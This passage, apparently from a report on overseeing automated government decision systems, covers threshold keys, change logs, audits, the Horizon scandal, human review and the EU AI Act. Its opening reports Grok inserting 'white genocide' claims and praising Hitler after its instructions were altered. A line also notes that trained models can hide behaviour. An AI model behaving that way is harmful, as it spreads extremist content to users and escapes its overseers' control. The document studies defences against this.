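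- In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff watch the answers around the clock.
- In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to code outside the model had been live for 16 hours and had brought in old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

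These are the company's own explanations, and outsiders can't confirm who made the changes or why. The July incident is the most useful for an agency because it came after the May reforms. Publishing the main prompt is not enough if other parts of the software can add instructions, so the agency has to record the complete text that reaches the model.

A harmful instruction may also sound sensible. Suppose someone adds this line to the benefit office's prompt: "Treat irregular wage payments as a possible sign of undeclared income." Marta could come under suspicion for having two paydays in one month, and so could everyone else on her pay cycle, all from the same afternoon. A reviewer might well approve the line as a precaution against fraud. The office should therefore test every new instruction on past claims before using it, as it would new code. Testing won't find every problem, since a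 trained model can also contain hidden behaviour that needs no change to the prompt.

### Splitting a key among trustees

Rules about approval only work if people follow them, but cryptography can make it technically impossible for one person to act alone. A threshold key is a cryptographic key split among n people so that any k of them can use it. An office could program its servers to accept a new version only if it is signed with such a key, or lock its most sensitive records with one.

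The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

y = 7 + 3x

The first trustee gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two trustees can draw the line through their points and read off the secret at x = 0. One trustee alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could have any value at x = 0. To require three trustees, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems apply the same idea with very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders.

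If the trustees put the key together on one computer, whoever controls that computer can keep a copy. In better systems, each trustee uses their own share separately and the software combines only the results, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Splitting a key can also lock everyone out. In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional association of cryptographers, ran its annual election on Helios, an online voting system. Three trustees each held a part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his part and could not recover it, so nobody could read the result. The association cancelled the election and held another, this time requiring only two of the three trustees. A benefit office that splits a key could lose a part in the same way.

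### How many trustees to require

We can compare the association's two arrangements with some invented figures. Suppose each of three trustees loses their key with probability 0.02 and turns corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If the office needs all three, one lost key is enough to lock it out, but an abuse takes three corrupt trustees:

loss = 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

abuse = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

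If any two are enough, the office is locked out only when at least two lose their keys, and two corrupt trustees can abuse it:

loss = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

abuse = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

| Trustees required | Chance of losing the key | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
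| 4 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |

Requiring two of three trustees instead of all three makes a loss about 50 times less likely and an abuse 58 times more likely. With these figures, two of three is the better choice unless an abuse would do more than about eight times as much damage as a loss. Requiring three of five makes both risks lower than requiring two of three, and requiring four of five makes both lower than requiring three of three, but the office then has to find five people who are careful, honest and reachable.

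A corrupt trustee can also do harm by refusing to take part. If refusals count as losses, each trustee is unavailable with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The chance of a lockout rises to 19% if the office needs all three trustees, but only to 1.4% if it needs two. Requiring all three gives each trustee a veto, which someone could use for blackmail.

All of these figures assume that the trustees fail independently, which is not true of three colleagues who keep the same model of USB stick in the same safe. In March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt about 2,000 electronic ballots because of trouble with the USB sticks needed to unlock them. Officials had more than one stick, so the problem probably had a shared cause rather than one person's carelessness. A threshold would not help if every share depended on the same faulty device or program. A canton that has already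 counted the paper votes also cannot repeat its election as easily as a professional association can.

The trustees should therefore store their shares on different kinds of device, in different buildings, and unlock a test file together before anyone relies on the key. They should repeat the test every few months, because a memory stick can stop working in that time. Losing the only key to encrypted records makes them permanently unreadable, whereas if an office loses the key that signs new software versions, its engineers can install a replacement on each server, though this takes time and briefly weakens security.

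### Approvals, change logs and separate roles

Most changes are too small and frequent for a ceremony with trustees. For these, an agency can use three ordinary controls:

| Control | What it is meant to prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One person changing a rule alone | The second person approves without reading, or the first controls both accounts |
| Public change log | Secret changes, and later denials | Some changes never enter the log, or nobody reads it |
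| Separate builder, operator and auditor | One organisation making a change and hiding it | All three answer to the same boss or rely on the same contractor |

Two-person approval means nobody can put a change into effect until a second person agrees to it. Suppose 20 people can change the benefit program, and each has a 0.5% chance of turning corrupt in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.5%, but the chance that at least two do is only 0.45%, and those two would still have to find each other. Giving fewer people access also helps. With four people, the chance that at least one turns corrupt is 2%.

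The calculation is too optimistic if a corrupt programmer can fool an honest reviewer, which may be fairly easy when reviewers are as overloaded as the ones He and colleagues studied. A junior employee may also be afraid to refuse a director's change. It helps if the software picks the reviewer, so that the programmer can't always go to the same friendly colleague. The rule also has to cover settings and prompts as well as code.

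A change log records what changed, when, who proposed it and who approved it. Developers can make the log hard to rewrite by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry from March, the hashes of all the later entries no longer match. This only protects the public if outsiders keep their own copies, since an administrator who controls the only copy can recalculate the whole chain. A newspaper or a court could store the latest hash every day at almost no cost.

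The hashes prove that nobody has altered the recorded changes, but they can't prove that the record is complete. To check that, an auditor has to compare the log with the running system. If the servers have a program or setting that isn't in the log, someone has made a change without recording it. The public version also needs plain descriptions, such as "lowered the income limit from 1,000 to 900 euros" instead of "updated parameter 17", so that claimants' advisers can understand a change and question it quickly. An office may delay publishing a security repair until it has installed it everywhere, but it should publish the hash at once so that it can't change the entry afterwards.

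Separating roles means that the people who write the program can't install it, those who run it can't edit it, and the auditor can do neither but can see everything. One agency, AKSHI, both developed and runs Diella. This arrangement is common, and it may be hard to avoid in a small country with too few specialists to staff three organisations. A small agency could at least buy its audits from a university or another country's audit office. The auditor needs a budget and a term of office that the agency's head can't cut. The auditor also needs direct access to the servers, because an operator who chooses what the auditor sees can hide an unauthorised version of the program.

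Emergencies make all these controls harder to follow. If the system fails at 3 a.m. on the day before payments go out, the engineer on duty may have to repair it before anyone else can approve the change. Banning such repairs would probably lead staff to share passwords, which is worse. The office can instead keep a sealed emergency account. Opening it alerts the auditor immediately, the system records every command, and the change expires after 24 hours unless someone else approves it. If staff open the account every week, either the system is in poor condition or they are using the account to get around the rules.

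The list of people who may approve changes is also a setting that somebody can edit. An administrator who can add a second account to that list can approve their own work, and if they can also switch off the alerts, they can do so without anyone being notified. Changes to the list, the log and the alerts therefore need the strictest approval, and they are rare enough that the office can reasonably ask its key trustees to sign each one. A staged release can't replace this approval, because a dishonest developer can keep a hidden condition switched off until the last group has the new version.

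## Checking decisions and governing without the system

Tests, audits and split keys protect the software, but any of them can fail without anyone noticing. An agency can also check the decisions themselves against evidence that the software can't change. This can expose a wrong decision whether it comes from a bug, a misread law or a corrupt administrator.

### Software independence in elections

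Election officials met this problem when they bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only electronically. If anyone doubted the result, officials could recount only the machine's own records. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a way to tell such machines from better ones. A system is software-independent if an unnoticed bug or alteration in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

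The definition allows the software to have bugs. In a later article with the same title, Rivest (2008) suggests imagining that you can secretly replace every program in the system. If you could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. He advises readers to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

Paper ballots let officials check a machine count without relying on the machine. The voter marks a sheet of paper, a scanner counts it, and officials keep the paper. If the scanner miscounts, people can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest calls this strong software independence, because officials can correct the result without holding another election. In the weak form, they can detect the error but can't correct the result without a new election.

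The evidence has to cover everything that could change the outcome. One of his examples is electronic poll books, the lists in which officials mark who has voted. If these leave no paper record, nobody can check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters, even if the ballots are on paper.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots help only if somebody checks them, but counting them all by hand is expensive. In a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, officials check a random sample of ballots and keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected.

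Suppose the scanners report 60% of the votes for Anna and 40% for Boris. In one version of the audit:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, read it and put it back.
3. If it is for Anna, multiply the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If it is for Boris, multiply by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
4. Stop and confirm Anna's victory if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise draw again, or give up and count every ballot.

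If Anna did not really win, at most half of the ballots are for her. The average multiplier is then at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the score, which starts at 1, doesn't grow on average. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

If the reported shares are right, the audit needs to check about 150 ballots on average, whether the election had 10,000 voters or 10 million. With a 51–49 result, it needs to check about 15,000. Close elections therefore require checking many more ballots, but they are also the ones whose results a small error could change.

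The calculation assumes that the paper record is complete, that nobody has tampered with it and that it shows what voters wanted. The last assumption is doubtful when a machine prints the ballot. In an experiment in Michigan, published in 2020, researchers altered one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of the participants looked at their ballots at all, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

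### Deciding a sample of cases again

An agency can do something similar by keeping evidence outside the system and having people re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers.

| | Evidence outside the system | How to decide again | If the result was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Payslips, and a dated receipt listing what the claimant submitted | An official applies the law to the payslips | Find similar cases and pay the arrears |
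| Taxes | Employers' payroll files, bank statements | Another tax officer recalculates the bill | Refund the difference with interest |
| Tenders | Copies of the sealed bids at the audit office | A separate panel scores every bid | Suspend the award before work starts |

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no wrong decisions. Reviewing 300 cases at half an hour each takes 150 hours, about a month's work for one official.

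The office is more likely to find wrong refusals if it samples refusals rather than all decisions. In the earlier example, 40,000 claimants each got one wrong refusal a year. That is one in 300 of the year's 12 million monthly decisions, so a random sample of 300 decisions would have a 37% chance of missing them all. If the office refused 400,000 monthly claims a year, one refusal in ten would be wrong, and a random sample of 30 refusals would have only a 4% chance of missing the problem. The office should still sample approvals separately, because nobody complains about those.

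The list of cases to sample from must also come from outside the system. If a corrupt developer has sent Marta's claim to a queue that nobody opens, it won't appear in any list of completed decisions. Sampling from the post room's log or the receipts, which serve the same purpose as Rivest's poll book, could find it. The office should draw the sample at random, for example by rolling dice in public, and only after the decisions are final, so that nobody can arrange for the sampled cases to look good.

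After a check finds mistakes, the office still has to estimate how many others there are and find them. If three of the 300 decisions are wrong, the error rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%, or 2,000 to 29,000 wrong decisions in a million. The three errors may have a common cause, such as a month with two paydays, and the office can then search all its records for cases that share it.

Election auditors can ignore errors too small to change the winner, but in a benefit office every wrong decision affects someone. Checking a sample of decisions can reveal that refusals like Marta's are wrong. However, if her case is not in the sample and the error in it has an unusual cause, she still needs her payslips, a letter giving the real reasons for the refusal, and an appeal to someone who will look at the evidence.

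### Where the idea fails

A second decision is a useful check only if both decisions should be the same. Suppose two experienced inspectors disagree on 10% of building permits, and a learned model disagrees with an inspector on 12%. In a sample of 300, that is 36 disagreements instead of an expected 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a large, statistically clear difference would not show whether the model or the inspector was right. The office can still check whether the model read the correct drawings and whether its stated reasons match the file.

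Rivest accepts a similar limit for voting. A touch screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter may influence voters, but there is no correct outcome to compare the result with until they have chosen. A claim form that discourages people from applying causes the same problem, because a sample of claims leaves out people who gave up.

The check also fails if the second decision repeats the assumptions of the first. An official who averaged a year's income, as Robodebt did, would have confirmed most of its debts. And the check fails when the only evidence comes from the system under suspicion, as happened with British subpostmasters.

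### The Horizon scandal

Horizon is an accounting system that the Post Office, a state-owned company, introduced in its branches from 1999. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were personally liable if their branch held less cash than Horizon showed.

Some of the shortfalls never existed. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash, but the screen appeared to freeze. Each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again, and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

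Horizon kept running despite its errors, and its figures were right for most branches on most days. The Post Office took this as a reason to trust the system, investigated subpostmasters itself and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. About 236 went to prison (City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*). The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help (Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026)). A public inquiry considers it a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

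A rough calculation shows why Horizon's general reliability was such poor evidence. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and Horizon wrongly reports a large shortfall once in 10,000 times. It is right 99.99% of the time but still reports about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 30 real thefts a year also cause shortfalls, about a third of the people under suspicion are innocent. A court sees only the branches with shortfalls, so the millions of correct balances elsewhere are little help in judging the case in front of it.

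The Post Office could have compared a sample of disputed accounts with records from banks, customers and cash deliveries. Subpostmasters tried this themselves, but they could not see most of the data behind the figures. In 2019 a group of 555 won in the High Court, where they could hire experts and obtain Fujitsu's internal records.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* explains. To rebut this presumption, a defendant usually needs evidence from inside the system, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence.

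Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have again relied on the older presumption that the computer was working properly, which came from cases about mechanical instruments (Green, 2023, in *Computer says guilty*).

Section 69 alone might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, so a confident Post Office witness might have satisfied the test too. New Law Journal reports that the Ministry of Justice also argues that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. The inquiry heard supporting evidence that prosecution witnesses changed their statements when the Post Office prompted them and that lawyers withheld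 evidence that would have undermined their cases, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*.

But the presumption made those failures easier, because nobody needed to ask for the system's list of known bugs. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must at least ask for that list, and somebody then has to hand it over or lie about it.

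Reform has been slow. The government called for evidence in January 2025, and it worries that requiring proof for every device would delay trials, because so many cases now involve text messages and other digital records (Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a submission from a research project based at Northumbria University, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated, rule-based devices. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that every phone works. Horizon followed fixed rules, so the level of scrutiny would have to depend on the amount of outside oversight as well as on complexity.

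The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to replace it with a right to challenge computer evidence. The government preferred to change court procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron called the procedural change a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would make their case without access to the system. A bug in the courts service's own software also made evidence disappear, or seem to, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports.

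The inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. This volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves blame for a later volume (The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*). But it finds that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs and that the Post Office should have known. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and the government had paid more than £1 billion by June 2025. A year later, MPs were urging ministers to clear the remaining claims in one scheme by the end of 2026 (Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*).

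The police are investigating possible crimes by people involved in the prosecutions. As of May 2026, they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more money (Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*). By the end of November they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

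Without waiting for the law to change, a public body can hand over the bug list, change log and remote-access log for any computer record it uses against someone. It can also refuse to demand money or prosecute based only on a disputed record.

### Why human approval often adds little

Many agencies promise that an official will approve every automated decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city where caseworkers use a program that encodes welfare law. The city's public register of algorithms states that caseworkers have the final say. Eight city employees, ombudsmen and campaigners mapped the system and identified dangers missing from the register, including people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. A register entry about human discretion also doesn't show how often caseworkers overrule the program.

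Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares such officials with Chinese emperors who kept the right to decide but relied on ministers to select and summarise the documents. When approving a polished draft takes much less work than reconstructing the file, approval becomes a formality. Niu also finds that countries with more capable, digitised administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. These administrations may hide their failures better, or they may simply have fewer.

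Experiments on deference to algorithms have had mixed results. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) asked 528 people to choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without biased advice, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. But in experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal about an algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. Officials may defer to any confident recommendation, which would still be a problem if computers now make most recommendations.

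Lack of time is easier to measure. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. The benefit office would need 250 full-time officials to review 4,000 claims a day properly, at half an hour each. With 25 officials, it would have three minutes for each claim.

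Officials can also lose the skills they need to check decisions or govern without the system. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for some bowel examinations, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload, and examining a bowel is unlike reading a benefit claim. But the drop appeared within a few months, and an agency that automates for ten years should expect a larger one.

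An office can test its reviewers before relying on them. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice. The office could similarly add 100 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to a month's work, making sure that no letters go out for them. If reviewers catch only 20, about four in five real errors of the same kind are probably getting through. The office might then do better to drop the three-minute approvals and have officials properly decide the difficult cases and a few hundred random ones. This also keeps up their skill, if they decide before seeing the computer's answer.

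### A plan for working without the system

An office that finds a serious error may have to switch the system off. It then needs a fallback procedure so officials can keep working when the system is down or nobody trusts it. The procedure should specify in advance what happens to each kind of decision.

| Decision | How long it can wait | What happens meanwhile | Who may decide on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
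| Benefit already in payment | Not past payday | Pay last month's amount again | Nobody needs to |
| New claim from someone without money | One day | Pay a fixed advance | Any trained clerk, up to 200 euros |
| Other new claims | Two weeks | Keep the original application date | A senior clerk |
| Tax assessment | Several weeks | Extend deadlines, charge no interest | Nobody |
| Building permit | Several weeks | No permit, except for urgent safety repairs | An inspector |
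| Tender | Until the system returns | Extend the deadline, award nothing | A panel, for emergencies |
| Debt collection or prosecution | Indefinitely | Stop | Nobody |

When a benefits system fails, repeating last month's payments is often better than stopping them. Suppose a million people receive 200 euros a month, and 1% of them stop qualifying each month. Repeating the payments for a month costs the state 2 million euros in overpayments, some of which it can recover. Stopping them withholds 198 million euros from people who are entitled to the money. The case for repeating payments weakens as the outage goes on, because more people stop qualifying each month, so the plan needs a date on which officials review the default. If the system is running but making errors, the office should repeat the last payments from before the errors began.

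Work already under way when the system fails needs a separate rule. Clerks need enough information to finish the cases in front of them, just as controllers kept enough radar and radio to land aircraft during the US ground stop. For example, an encrypted laptop that works without a network could hold a weekly list of claimants, amounts and bank details.

Clerks should record paper decisions on numbered forms and give each claimant a copy. When the system returns, staff have to enter each form with both the decision date and the entry date, so that a claimant whose form waits two weeks doesn't lose two weeks' money. A second person should compare each entry with the paper, and the office should check for people who claimed at two counters. The system must not silently recalculate and overturn a clerk's decision. Three days without the system would leave the office with 12,000 forms. At ten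 minutes each, entering them would take 2,000 hours, or a week for 50 clerks, who would also have that week's new claims to deal with.

### What a rehearsal reveals

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service, the HSE, shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper, and staff lost access to email and patients' records. The attackers gave away the decryption key within a week, but recovery took more than four months.

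The consultancy PwC reviewed the response for the HSE and found that the HSE had no plan for losing so many systems at once. Staff had to work out during the crisis which applications existed and which to restore first. The HSE could have discovered these gaps earlier by asking one hospital to practise working without computers for three hours on a quiet afternoon.

A benefit office would probably find smaller problems too: the forms are on the shared drive, the list of authorised clerks names two people who have retired, and the door to the paper archive has an electronic lock. A discussion around a table won't reveal most of them, because people describe what they believe would happen.

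A reasonable schedule is a discussion every three months, a half-day of working on paper at one office every six months, and a yearly exercise in which staff cut off the real system and later enter the paper decisions. If a quarter of the clerks leave each year, some new clerks will work for months without having seen the forms, even with a yearly exercise. The office should also rehearse the return to normal, since many rehearsals stop when the system comes back, and staff never practice clearing the backlog.

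### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, but not AI used for tenders.

| Subject | Main requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, including backups or fail-safe plans. | Whether the office can work without the system |
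| Human oversight by design (Article 14) | People must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. | Whether they have time to do so |
| Human oversight in use (Article 26) | The agency must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. | How many cases each person may handle |

The articles in the table don't require an agency to re-decide a random sample of cases or to rehearse working on paper. A second server may satisfy much of the robustness requirement, although it would repeat every wrong decision. "Support" for human overseers could reasonably mean giving them enough time, but an agency that gives them three minutes per claim can argue otherwise until a court or regulator decides.

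These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use, so an agency needs to check which deadline covers its system.

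The Act may not apply to old-fashioned benefits software, because its definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, however serious the consequences. Horizon and the program that refused Marta would probably both have fallen outside that definition.
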